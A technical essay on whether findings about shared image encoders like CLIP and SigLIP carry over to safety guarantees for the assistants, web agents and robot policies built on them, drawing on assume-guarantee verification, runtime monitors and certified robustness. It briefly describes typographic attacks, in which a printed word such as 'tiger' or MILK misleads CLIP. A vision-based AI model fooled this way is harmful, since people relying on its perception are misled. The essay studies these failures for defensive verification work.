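# Can understanding of a shared component transfer to guarantees about systems built on it?

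## Shared encoders, the systems built on them, and the question of transfer

A pretrained image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can use. Training one from scratch takes a hundred million images or more, so developers rarely do it for a single product. Instead, they connect an existing encoder to another component, such as a language model that answers questions about photographs or a controller for a robot arm. Xiao's *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* reviews more than 70 models that combine vision with language. For about two years from 2023, most such models contained the same encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP with 304 million parameters.

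A result can be true of a shared encoder without implying anything about a system built on it, because a description of the encoder leaves out how the system's builders later changed it and which of its vectors they use. So even with reuse on this scale, one careful study of the encoder may not give every builder results they can adopt.

### How the encoders work

Nearly all of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector (a "token"), and pass the tokens through a stack of layers where each token picks up information from the others. A 336-by-336-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 576 tokens. CLIP and DINOv2 add a "class token", which starts out the same for every image and comes to summarize the whole image.

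The encoders differ mainly in training. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder alongside a text encoder on about 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pulls an image's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other captions in the batch. Google's SigLIP also uses two networks, but it classifies each image–caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, without comparing it with the other captions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor that adds captioning and the prediction of hidden patches, and learns from a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. DINOv2 learns without any text. One copy of the network (the "student") receives crops of an image, or an image with patches hidden. Training pushes its output towards that of a second, slowly updated copy (the "teacher"), which receives a different or fuller view of the same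 image. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts DINOv2's training set at roughly 142 million curated images. In Xiao's comparison, the encoders trained with text do better at recognising meaning and reading print, while those trained without it do better at counting, depth and spatial relations.

CLIP can classify images with no further training. A user writes each candidate label as a sentence ("a photo of a tabby cat"), encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Writing the word "tiger" across a photograph of something else can change the classification to tiger, which researchers call a typographic attack. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, attribute this vulnerability to CLIP's training on images and text together. That is plausible, since web captions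 often repeat words visible in the picture, and a printed word is usually good evidence of what an object is.

Suppose someone writes MILK on a bottle of detergent, and CLIP's vector for a photograph of the bottle moves towards its vector for "milk". Can we infer anything from this about a kitchen robot that uses CLIP?

### Assistants, agents and robot policies

An assistant, as used here, is a language model that receives image vectors and answers in text. A projector, often just two small layers, converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model takes as input, and the language model processes them alongside the user's words. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 is a current example, and its encoder's weights are frozen while the language model trains. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest models use an encoder of 150 million parameters and two larger ones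 use a different encoder of 550 million. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder, only a single matrix multiplication that maps raw patches into the language model. Anyone reporting a finding about "the Gemma 4 encoder" therefore needs to specify which encoder, and the finding cannot apply to the 12-billion-parameter model.

An agent runs the same arrangement in a loop. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes one that operates a web browser. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, the task and its recent actions, and outputs a short written rationale and an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The browser executes the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Gupta and colleagues started from Molmo 2, an assistant with a SigLIP 2 encoder, and fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model. Treating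 written words as evidence is mostly correct for this agent, because a button marked "Buy" is a buy button. The same tendency could mislead the kitchen robot, so whether it counts as a fault depends on the system.

A robot policy maps images and instructions to movements. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a current policy from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an earlier Google assistant, including that model's image encoder. A separate network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the assistant's internal vectors to produce the next 50 steps of movement. The assistant part is trained further on robot data, so "initialised from Gemma 3" describes only the encoder's starting weights. Ai and colleagues also changed the encoder's design so that it compresses several past camera frames into the space of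 one. Other policies leave the encoder unchanged, such as the navigation policy in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026), which keeps both SigLIP and the projector frozen throughout training.

A frozen encoder can still differ from the public version it came from. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP encoder that Google fine-tuned on data from visual assistant tasks, then froze and used in three sizes of model. Anyone who studies the public SigLIP weights is therefore studying a related encoder, not the one in Gemma 3. This difference is easy to miss. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses Gemma 3 as its example of a "pure" SigLIP encoder, in contrast to one that changed during joint training with a language model.

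Names and sizes are also a poor guide to whether two systems contain the same encoder weights. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders of several assistant families, checked against the released configuration files. The three Gemma 3 models share one set of encoder weights. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the encoder is trained jointly with the language model, so two models in the same family can list an identical encoder but contain different weights. Developers can also have reasons to keep training an encoder that is frozen in another product. Experiments on whether freezing the encoder makes for better assistants have given mixed results, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), but for that model, which produces vectors for comparing text and images, further training of a Gemma 4 encoder greatly improved performance on tasks that involve images.

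### The interface

Even if two systems use encoders with identical weights, they may take different vectors from them. The interface is the exact set of vectors that the rest of the system receives, including which layer and tokens they come from.

CLIP's training scores one vector per image, the pooled embedding, which is the class token after the last layer multiplied by a final matrix. Classification by caption uses this embedding, and much interpretability research describes it because CLIP's text vectors can be used to put its content into words. LLaVA is the 2023 assistant that popularised joining a frozen CLIP to a language model. Its standard configuration instead uses the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer and drops the class token.

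The researcher therefore studies the pooled embedding, while the language model receives the patch tokens, a different function of the same image. For the detergent bottle, the pooled embedding has to combine the bottle and its label into one vector. The patch tokens over the label may still carry the word while their neighbours carry the bottle's shape, in which case the language model has the information to tell the two apart. Alternatively, the encoder's layers may already have mixed the word and the shape. The pooled embedding can't show which happened, because it could drift towards "milk" in either case.

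The layer that supplies the vectors can also vary among systems that follow the LLaVA pattern. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which compares encoders within a LLaVA-type assistant, takes the established encoders' vectors from their final block. This is an odd choice for CLIP, whose training score depends only on the class token and so does not directly shape the final layer's patch outputs. Training does shape them in SigLIP 2, because its pooled vector is a learned weighted combination of the patch outputs.

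The encoder's output also changes before it reaches the language model. Gemma 4 pools each three-by-three block of patch vectors into one, so a printed label that fills a single 16-pixel patch shares a vector with eight neighbouring patches. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) describes two robot policies that both inherit SigLIP encoders. SmolVLA's language model receives 64 tokens of 960 numbers each, while that of π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, receives 256 tokens of 2,048 numbers each. A statement about "what SigLIP represents" would have to be restated for each policy.

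### Probes, features and steering

The simplest way to find out what a vector contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from it. If a probe can tell from the patch tokens whether the picture contains printed text, the tokens contain that information, but that doesn't mean anything downstream uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose the property in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

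$$x = b + \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, n_j + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of one token at a chosen layer, $b$ is a constant vector, and each $n_j$ is a direction of length one, which researchers call a feature. The number $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in $x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total strength, which drives most of the $f_j(x)$ to zero. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reproduce. The language model in an assistant receives $x$ with this error included, so an account of the features covers only part of the model's input.

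In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on all the tokens at the second-to-last layer of a CLIP encoder. It expands each vector of 768 numbers into a dictionary of 49,152 features. To label a feature, they collected the images that activate it most strongly. For example, one feature responds to the printed word MILK.

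What counts as "a few directions" depends on the model and the type of token. Joseph and colleagues found between 300 and 700 active features per patch token in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. CLIP's class token had few active features in the early layers and many from about the sixth or seventh layer. A dictionary that suits the class token may therefore describe the patch tokens badly, which matters if an assistant receives the patch tokens rather than the class token.

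Steering means changing a feature's value while the network runs and recording what follows. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a fixed value across all patches, and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of some 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features tested at one late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold for steerability, and about 100 could push all the probability onto a single word. Many of the rest had little effect or a diffuse one. This does not prove their labels wrong. A feature might act only in combination with others, the artificial setting might push the network into a state it never normally reaches, or the vocabulary might lack the right word. (The same method has a practical use: suppressing features that respond to written words makes CLIP harder to fool with a label.)

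### How much a finding claims

In the test images examined, the MILK feature's direction was most active where the word appeared. This observation alone doesn't establish whether the direction would also respond to a plain white carton, or whether CLIP's output depends on it.

An intervention can show that the output depends on a feature. Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, removed selected features and measured the change in classification. If removing a feature reliably changes the answer, the intervention confirms a regularity, but only on a sample of images and for a particular output. Their SAE sits at the same relative depth from which LLaVA takes its patch tokens, which looks promising for transfer, but they tested its effects on CLIP's classification, a step that LLaVA does not contain. The CLIP encoders also differ. Lim and colleagues used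 one with 16-pixel patches, Joseph and colleagues used one with 32-pixel patches, and LLaVA uses a larger model with 14-pixel patches.

The strongest kind of finding is a bound proved for every input in a set. A typical one would state that if an image changes by less than some amount $r$, the encoder's output changes by less than $\delta$. Because the proof doesn't rely on sampling, the bound covers images that nobody has tested. But its scope is narrow. A bound for slight changes in brightness doesn't cover writing MILK on a bottle, which changes many pixels by a lot.

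Greater certainty about an encoder does not necessarily improve our understanding of a system built on it. If an assistant's language model receives patch tokens from an earlier layer of CLIP, a proved bound on CLIP's pooled embedding does not bound those tokens. A modest observation about the tokens may be more useful to someone building the assistant.

### The question in exact form

$E$ is the encoder that somebody studied, $E^*$ is the encoder as it exists inside the finished system, with its output taken at the interface, and $R$ is the rest of the system. Given an image $x$ and other inputs $u$ (a question, an instruction, a robot's joint angles), the system produces $R(E^*(x), u)$.

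A finding about the encoder says that for every image $x$ in a set $X$, the vectors $E(x)$ have property $C$. Observations and interventions support a weaker claim, that $C$ holds for nearly every image in $X$, as far as the tests went. People want a claim about the system's output, that $R(E^*(x), u)$ has property $P$ for every image $x$ in $D$, the set of images the system will receive in use. In the kitchen, $C$ might be that the vectors for a detergent bottle marked MILK stay clearly apart from those for a bottle of milk, and $P$ might be that a robot sent for milk does not come back with detergent.

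The first statement does not refer to $E^*$, $R$, $D$ or $P$. Computer scientists who verify software and hardware have long faced similar gaps. One of their methods is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove a property of a whole system from separate claims about its parts. For a shared encoder, the question is what else must be true of $E^*$, $R$ and $D$ for $P$ to follow, given that $C$ holds of $E$ on $X$.

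## How formal verification combines claims about parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning came out of attempts to prove properties of programs that run at the same time. A proof about one program may not hold if another program can overwrite its variables while it runs, so the proof has to state what the other program will do. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, traces the approach to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981 and by Jones in 1981 and 1983. As *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) describes, Jones gave each program a rely condition, which sets out how other programs may interfere with it, and a guarantee condition, which limits how it may interfere with them.

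In 1984 Pnueli put the idea into a compact form, the triple $\langle A, M, P \rangle$. Here $M$ is a component, $P$ is a property and $A$ is an assumption about the component's surroundings. The triple is true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. A typical proof, according to Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), combines two triples to get a third:

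$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

If a component $M_1$ satisfies a property $P$ whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and a component $M_2$ satisfies $A in any environment, then the two running together satisfy $P$. Suppose $M_2$ is an encoder and $M_1$ is everything built on it. Then $A$ is what the encoder must provide, and the two can be analysed separately. The difficulty is choosing an $A$ that is weak enough for a real encoder to satisfy but strong enough to ensure that the rest of the system satisfies $P$.

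When two components each rely on the other's guarantee, both guarantees can fail. Suppose a controller keeps an aircraft near the centreline as long as its position estimates are accurate, and a camera network gives accurate estimates as long as the aircraft is near the centreline. Both statements can be true of an aircraft far off the line with bad estimates, since neither condition holds. Stark points out that rely and guarantee conditions can fit together perfectly in this way and still leave every guarantee unmet. Misra and Chandy avoided the problem by ordering the claims in time. In their version, a component's guarantee must hold at the start, and at each later step provided the rely condition held at all earlier steps. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, the two claims then support each other one step at a time.

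### A three-position taxiway

In a small example of the rule, an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway is −1, 0 or +1, and at −2 or +2 it has left the taxiway. An encoder with a small readout attached takes a camera image and reports a position. The controller moves the aircraft one step in the negative direction if the report is +1, one step in the positive direction if it is −1, and not at all if it is 0. The table gives the aircraft's next position in each case.

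| True position | Report: −1 | Report: 0 | Report: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 (off the taxiway) |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +2 (off the taxiway) | +1 | 0 |

The aircraft leaves the taxiway in only two of the nine cases, when it is at an edge and the encoder reverses the sign. A single such error is enough, so the system is safe exactly when the encoder never makes one. This is the weakest assumption under which the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, and it allows the encoder to report anything when the aircraft is at the centre.

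Suppose one encoder is right on 99% of images, and its errors are all reversals at an edge. An aircraft that starts at an edge can leave the taxiway on the first frame. A second encoder is right on only 80% of images, but its only error is to report 0 at an edge. The aircraft then stays where it is until a correct report brings it back, so it never leaves the taxiway. An accuracy benchmark would rank the first encoder higher, although the second is safer in this system.

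Real systems also tolerate some errors better than others. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that reads traffic lights. The car should never mistake red for green, but mistaking green for yellow might be tolerable because it need not lead to a traffic violation.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing system

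With nine cases, a person can find the weakest assumption by looking at the table. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest assumption for an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and returns the distance from the centreline in metres and the error in heading in degrees. The controller uses these to choose one of three commands: left, right or straight on. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties, which require that the aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the centreline and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

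Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into two parts. $M_1$ consists of the controller and a model of how the aircraft responds to commands (the dynamics), and $M_2$ consists of the network and the camera. In the simplest version, they divided position and heading into three bands each, which gives nine possible estimates. They wrote $M_1$ as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states with named events that lead from one state to another.

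They first checked $M_1$ with perfect estimates and found no way to reach an error, so any remaining failure had to come from perception. Next they let the estimates take any value at all, however wrong, and computed the weakest assumption as follows:

1. Add an error state, which $M_1$ enters whenever the aircraft breaks a safety property. Hide every event except the ones at the interface, which are the true states and the estimates.
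2. Work backwards from the error state. If some state leads to an error with no estimate in between, then perception can't prevent the error, so that state counts as an error too.
3. The same sequence of visible events may leave $M_1$ in any of several states. If one of them is an error, treat the whole sequence as an error.
4. Permit every sequence that $M_1$ can never produce, because it can do no harm.
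5. Delete the error state and everything that leads to it. What remains is $A$.

The resulting assumption $A$ is provably the weakest, meaning that $M_2$ satisfies $A$ if and only if the complete system satisfies $P$. A version of the assumption that refers only to estimates is also much smaller than $M_1$. With nine possible estimates, $M_1$ had 99 states and this version had 7. With 303, $M_1$ had 92,709 states and this version had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

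The version that includes the true states can be broken into rules for single images, which are easier to read. When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, only the three of the nine estimates that make the controller turn left are safe. One of these gets the position wrong and another gets the heading wrong. When the aircraft is in that band but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine are safe. A tester can check rules like these on one labelled photograph at a time, and a network that obeys all of them satisfies the full assumption. The industrial partner uses these rules to help write requirements for the network.

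Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images. The network placed the aircraft in the centre 68% of the time when it was in the left-hand band and 40% of the time when it was in the right-hand band. It never placed the aircraft on the opposite side. For position, TaxiNet therefore resembles the 80% encoder above, which is often wrong but in the harmless direction. It does worse on heading, reporting 11% of right-pointing aircraft as pointing left. If position and heading errors are independent, as the published model assumes, these rates give an unsafe estimate in about 26% of frames when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right.

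### A monitor in place of a proof

Completing the argument requires proving the premise that $M_2$ always satisfies $A$. Păsăreanu and colleagues judge this infeasible because the network is too complex to analyse exhaustively, and the proof would also need a mathematical model of the camera, the light and everything else that affects the picture. Given the error rates above, the premise is also false for TaxiNet, so it cannot be proved.

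A monitor therefore checks the assumption while the system is running, and aborts the operation as soon as an estimate in the sequence would break it. PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in models of this kind, confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety property. This result depends on the controller and the aircraft behaving as $M_1$ describes, but not on how good the network is.

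The monitor has to work without the aircraft's true position, because the network would be unnecessary if that position were available. An assumption that refers only to estimates is at least as strict as one that refers to both the estimates and the true position, and it is usually stricter. Some sequences of estimates are safe for one true position and unsafe for another, and a monitor that has only the estimates must always forbid them. In the taxiing model, the estimate-only assumption is no stricter, because the aircraft starts at a known point and every command moves it in a fixed way. The estimates determine the commands, which in turn determine the aircraft's position. If wind can push the aircraft sideways, the monitor has to allow for several possible positions and will stop the aircraft more often.

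Even without wind, it eventually stops the aircraft, because the probability that some estimate violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Păsăreanu and colleagues found this for two versions of the network, though the probability grew much more slowly for the more accurate one.

A monitor of this sort would be just as safe with an encoder that nobody had studied, provided that stopping is safe. Someone who understood the encoder could, however, forecast how often the system will stop and in which conditions.

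### Errors over a whole run

A per-image error rate that looks low can still be far too high for a system that acts repeatedly. Suppose each step has an independent 0.001 chance of a fatal error. The chance of getting through 500 steps is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, so about 39% of runs fail. At ten steps a second, each run lasts at most 50 seconds. Reducing the risk per run to 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 independent test images with no fatal errors.

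Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster. If a single error can cause a failure, clustering usually lowers the risk, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. If a failure takes several errors in a row, clustering raises it. However the errors depend on each other, the risk over 500 steps can't exceed 500 × 0.001, or 50%.

The same arithmetic limits more recent work on the taxiing problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of estimates. The method uses labelled images held back from training to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, say 95%. A "shield" then lets a controller's command through only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. The perception network in the simulated study is built on MobileNetV2, a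 widely reused image network, so it resembles systems with shared encoders more closely than TaxiNet does. However, the 95% describes the outputs of the finished perception network, and obtaining it required no findings about the pretrained part.

For a shielded system with perfect perception, the paper proves that if every permitted command has a risk of at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, as long as the shield always has a command to permit. With the strictest setting tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound for 20 steps is 88%, which rules out very little. The paper leaves the corresponding bound for imperfect perception to future work. Requiring the set of possible states to contain the true state with a probability higher than 95% makes the set larger. The vehicle then fails less often but gets stuck more often, because there is often no command that suits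 every state in the set.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate how often the network gives each report in each true state, with a confidence interval around every rate. The shield tracks all beliefs about the aircraft's position that are consistent with these intervals. It permits a command only if, under every such belief, the command is acceptable with probability at least $\beta$. If the true error rates lie within the intervals and an acceptable command keeps the aircraft in the safe region with probability at least $\gamma$, the whole system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. In the taxiing study $\gamma$ is 1 and the highest $\beta$ tested is 0.95, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is at most about 36%. In simulation, at the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5%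 of runs failed, 21.5% got stuck and 53% finished, while 35.5% failed under a simpler shield that ignores the uncertainty in the error rates. The better result is still far from what an airport would accept, even though the method assumes the aircraft's dynamics are known exactly.

### Four conditions for transfer

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed one system with one network, so they had no need to distinguish the network somebody studied from the network in use. With a shared encoder the two can differ. In the notation introduced earlier, the finding concerns $E(x)$ for images in $X$, while the finished system computes $R(E^*(x), u)$ for images in $D$. The properties $C$ and $P$ may refer to the image as well as to the vectors or the output. $P$ then follows from four conditions:

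| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Component claim | For every $x$ in $X$, $C(x, E(x))$ holds. |
| Preservation | For every $x$ in $X$, if $C(x, E(x))$ holds, then $C(x, E^*(x))$ holds. |
| Sufficiency | For every $x$ in $D$ and every $u$, if $C(x, E^*(x))$ holds, then $P(x, u, R(E^*(x), u))$ holds. |
| Input coverage | Every image in $D$ is also in $X$. |

Any image the system receives lies in $X$ because of input coverage, so the component claim implies that $C$ holds for the studied encoder. Preservation implies that $C$ also holds for the encoder in the system, and sufficiency then implies that the output has property $P$. Sufficiency is the original rule's premise about $M_1$, and the other three conditions together make up its premise about $M_2$. A system that fails one of these conditions may still be safe, but the reason must then come from something other than the study of the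 encoder.

Findings from interpretability research rarely hold for every image, so in practice each condition has a failure rate, and these rates add. If $C$ fails on 1% of the images in use and sufficiency fails on another 1%, $P$ can fail on 2%. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines machine-checked proofs, simulation tests and assumptions into a single lower bound for a whole system. When the tool joins two claims, it adds their failure rates and multiplies their confidence levels, so two claims at 99.9% confidence give a conclusion at 99.8%.

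#### The component claim

To serve as a component claim, an interpretability finding has to support the inference that the system's builder needs. The label of Lim and colleagues' MILK feature is based on the images that activate it most strongly, so it supports the inference that if the activation is very high, the image probably contains the word. A builder who wants to block the effect of misleading labels in images needs the converse, that the feature is active whenever the word is in the image. The converse can be false even when the first inference holds, for example if the feature misses small or handwritten labels. The claim also has to allow for the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

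The three-position taxiway shows why an average is a weak claim about a component. A builder who knows only that a probe is 99% accurate doesn't know which errors make up the other 1%.

People agreed in advance on what TaxiNet's output means, which isn't true of most encoders. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the vectors that such systems compute with and the positions and speeds that engineers use in specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting an explicit description of the scene between the neural network and the rest of the system. The interface's specification would state the vocabulary of objects, the units, the uncertainty and the conditions in which the output is reliable, and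 it would include a way to report "unknown". The assistants and robot policies described earlier pass hundreds of vectors straight through without such a description. Interpretability research could perhaps supply the vocabulary afterwards, using features or probes in place of agreed terms, but the resulting labels would be hypotheses about the vectors rather than definitions.

#### Preservation

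If the system uses the study's encoder with its weights frozen, and the same image preparation, layer and tokens, $E^*$ equals $E$ and preservation holds automatically. If anything differs, as CLIP's pooled embedding does from LLaVA's patch tokens, someone has to check whether preservation holds.

Vin and colleagues note that small changes, such as fine-tuning a learned component, can invalidate all the analysis done so far. If the system is split into components, only the changed component needs a fresh analysis. This helps less with a shared encoder, because the encoder is often the component that changes, and its analysis is what people hoped to reuse.

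After fine-tuning, the check has to measure $C$ itself on the new weights, because good benchmark results don't show that $C$ still holds. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 80% encoder from the taxiway example and ends up with the 99% encoder. Every accuracy score improves, but the encoder loses the property that kept the aircraft on the taxiway. The check also has to take much less work than the original study, or there is little point in reusing the study.

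#### Sufficiency

Sufficiency depends on the rest of the system, so no study of the encoder alone can establish it. Suppose wind pushes the taxiing aircraft one step outwards whenever the controller doesn't steer. A report of 0 at an edge now lets the aircraft go off that edge, so the 80% encoder has become unsafe without any change to its weights. This is one reason safety engineers argue that only whole systems can be called safe.

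Some designs make sufficiency easy to establish because they need little from the learned component. In one of Vin and colleagues' case studies, a simulated car brakes automatically according to its distance from the car ahead. It estimates this distance by taking the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a neural network that processes camera images. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee their accuracy in stated conditions, but the network has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within a given error of the truth, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. The builder therefore needs no claim about the network where both guarantees apply. These conditions made up 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing could focus on the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool could certify that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared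 with 91.55% when the system was tested as a single unit.

Systems built on shared encoders are seldom as forgiving as the taxiing controller, or at least the same method can't show that they are. The controller is a table that maps nine estimates to three commands, so the algorithm can search every possibility. In the robot policy π0.5, the language model receives more than half a million numbers per image and processes them with billions of parameters, so computing a weakest assumption by searching the system's states is infeasible. A weaker substitute is to intervene on the finished system, changing its vectors in ways that keep or break $C$ and checking whether $P$ still holds. Interventions give evidence only about the images and changes tested. Lim and colleagues' interventions on CLIP's classification are not evidence of sufficiency for an assistant, which has a different $R$.

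#### Input coverage

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu show how narrow the set $X$ can be when the claim about the component is proved. They worked with a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, grouped inputs with known answers into clusters, and tried to prove that the network behaves consistently in a region around each cluster. They succeeded for 177 regions: in 125, the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52, it never gives some particular wrong advice. For inputs outside the proved regions, they propose run-time guards that switch the system to a safe action.

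That network has five input numbers, while a 336-by-336 colour image has 338,688. A certified radius describes a region of small changes around a test image, and that region will almost never contain the next frame from a robot's camera. Interpretability studies use varied images, but their set $X$ has no clear boundary, so it is hard to tell whether a photograph from a dim kitchen falls inside it. A researcher can make the finding more useful by stating where the images came from, which conditions they include and where the finding began to fail.

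In a system that acts, $D$ also depends on the system's own behaviour. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their sets on images from random positions on the taxiway, but a running vehicle takes images from the positions its commands have brought it to. They acknowledge that the 95% need not hold for those images. Scarbro and Mangal address this shift by using a separate error rate for each true state, because a new controller changes how often the vehicle visits a state but not the error rate in that state. New weather or lighting can change the error rates themselves, and the confidence intervals give only limited protection against that.

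Misra and Chandy's ordering in time can help with the part of $D$ that the system controls. On the three-position taxiway, it is enough for $X$ to contain images from −1, 0 and +1. The aircraft starts at one of these positions, and if the component claim has held at every step so far, the aircraft is still at one of them when the camera takes the next image. The same argument could work for a web agent that starts on a page of a kind the finding covers, if its builders could show that every action it takes leads to another such page. The argument doesn't help with things the system doesn't control, such as fog or a change to a website's design.

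## Proofs that connect an encoder to what is built on it

A company that runs an encoder and a customer who builds on it can each prove half of a guarantee, even if the customer never has the encoder's weights. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) shows how to do this for encoders that companies offer over the internet. The customer sends an image, receives its vector, and passes the vector to their own small classifier. The guarantee is that no change to the image below a certain size, called the image's certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer.

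Qu and colleagues measure a change to an image by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so turning one white pixel black changes three values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73.

### A certificate in two halves

The customer first applies any existing certification method to the classifier alone, treating the vector as its input. This gives a distance $R_F$ such that the answer stays the same as long as the vector moves by less than $R_F$. The customer then sends the image and $R_F$ to the provider, who returns a radius $R$ for the image. Any change to the image smaller than $R$ moves the vector by less than $R_F$, so the answer stays the same.

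The provider finds $R$ by trial. Nobody can compute exactly how far a change of a given size could move the vector, because the encoder is too nonlinear. A method called CROWN gives an upper limit instead. It encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines, which yields a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the vector. If the $i$-th number can move down to $L_i$ or up to $U_i$ relative to its original value, the whole vector can move by at most

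$$R'_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \max(L_i^2, U_i^2)}$$

If $R'_F$ is below $R_F$, the trial size is safe and the provider tries a larger one. Otherwise the provider tries a smaller one. The search starts with the range from 0 to 10 and halves it until it is no wider than 0.001, which takes 14 rounds. $R'_F$ can overestimate the movement but never underestimates it, so the final $R$ is safe but may be smaller than necessary.

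This meets all four conditions for transfer. The provider proves the component claim, that every image within $R$ of the customer's image has a vector within $R_F$ of the original vector. The customer proves sufficiency. Preservation holds as long as the provider uses the same weights for both requests. Input coverage is limited to images within $R$ of the one the customer sent, but the customer can request a new certificate for each image that arrives. If someone has already tampered with an image by less than its certified radius, the classifier gives the same answer it would have given for the original. That answer may still be wrong, because a misclassified image can also have a certified radius.

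Splitting the proof in this way weakens the guarantee surprisingly little. Qu and colleagues compared their customers with customers who had the encoder's weights and could certify the encoder and classifier together. Across six comparisons, the split proof gave average radii 5% to 12% smaller. Part of that gap may come from training, since in three of the six the customers with the weights could also fine-tune the encoder.

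The choice of encoder matters far more. Qu and colleagues trained encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, and used them to classify SVHN, a set of photographed digits. The average certified radius was 0.011 with MoCo, a standard training method, and 0.014 with RoCL, which trains the encoder on images altered to mislead it. It was 0.275 with their own method, which adds a penalty based on each layer's spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch any vector. The product of these norms is an upper limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change in its input, and the penalty keeps the product small.

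RoCL's result shows that an encoder trained to resist attacks can still be hard to prove anything about. Similarly, some assistants use robust versions of CLIP that researchers have tested against attacks but not certified.

Even the best of these radii is small. A change of 0.275, spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, alters each value by about 0.005, or 1.3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The certificate doesn't cover turning a single white pixel black.

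The encoders were also tiny, each with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 550,000 weights. The version of CLIP common in assistants has roughly 550 times as many weights and takes in about 110 times as many colour values. The computation needed for each round of the provider's search grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, so a layer ten times as wide can need a thousand times as much.

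### Certificates for large encoders

A kind of certificate that needs less computation uses the Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that a change of size $e$ in the input changes the output by at most $L \cdot e$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, gives the certified radius, for changes measured as above, as the gap between the classifier's top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. Once $L$ is known, certifying an image takes only one run of the network.

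It is hard to find a useful $L$. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid value, but usually one that is far too large. If each of 24 layers can stretch a vector by up to 1.5 times, the product is about 16,800. The true constant is likely much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

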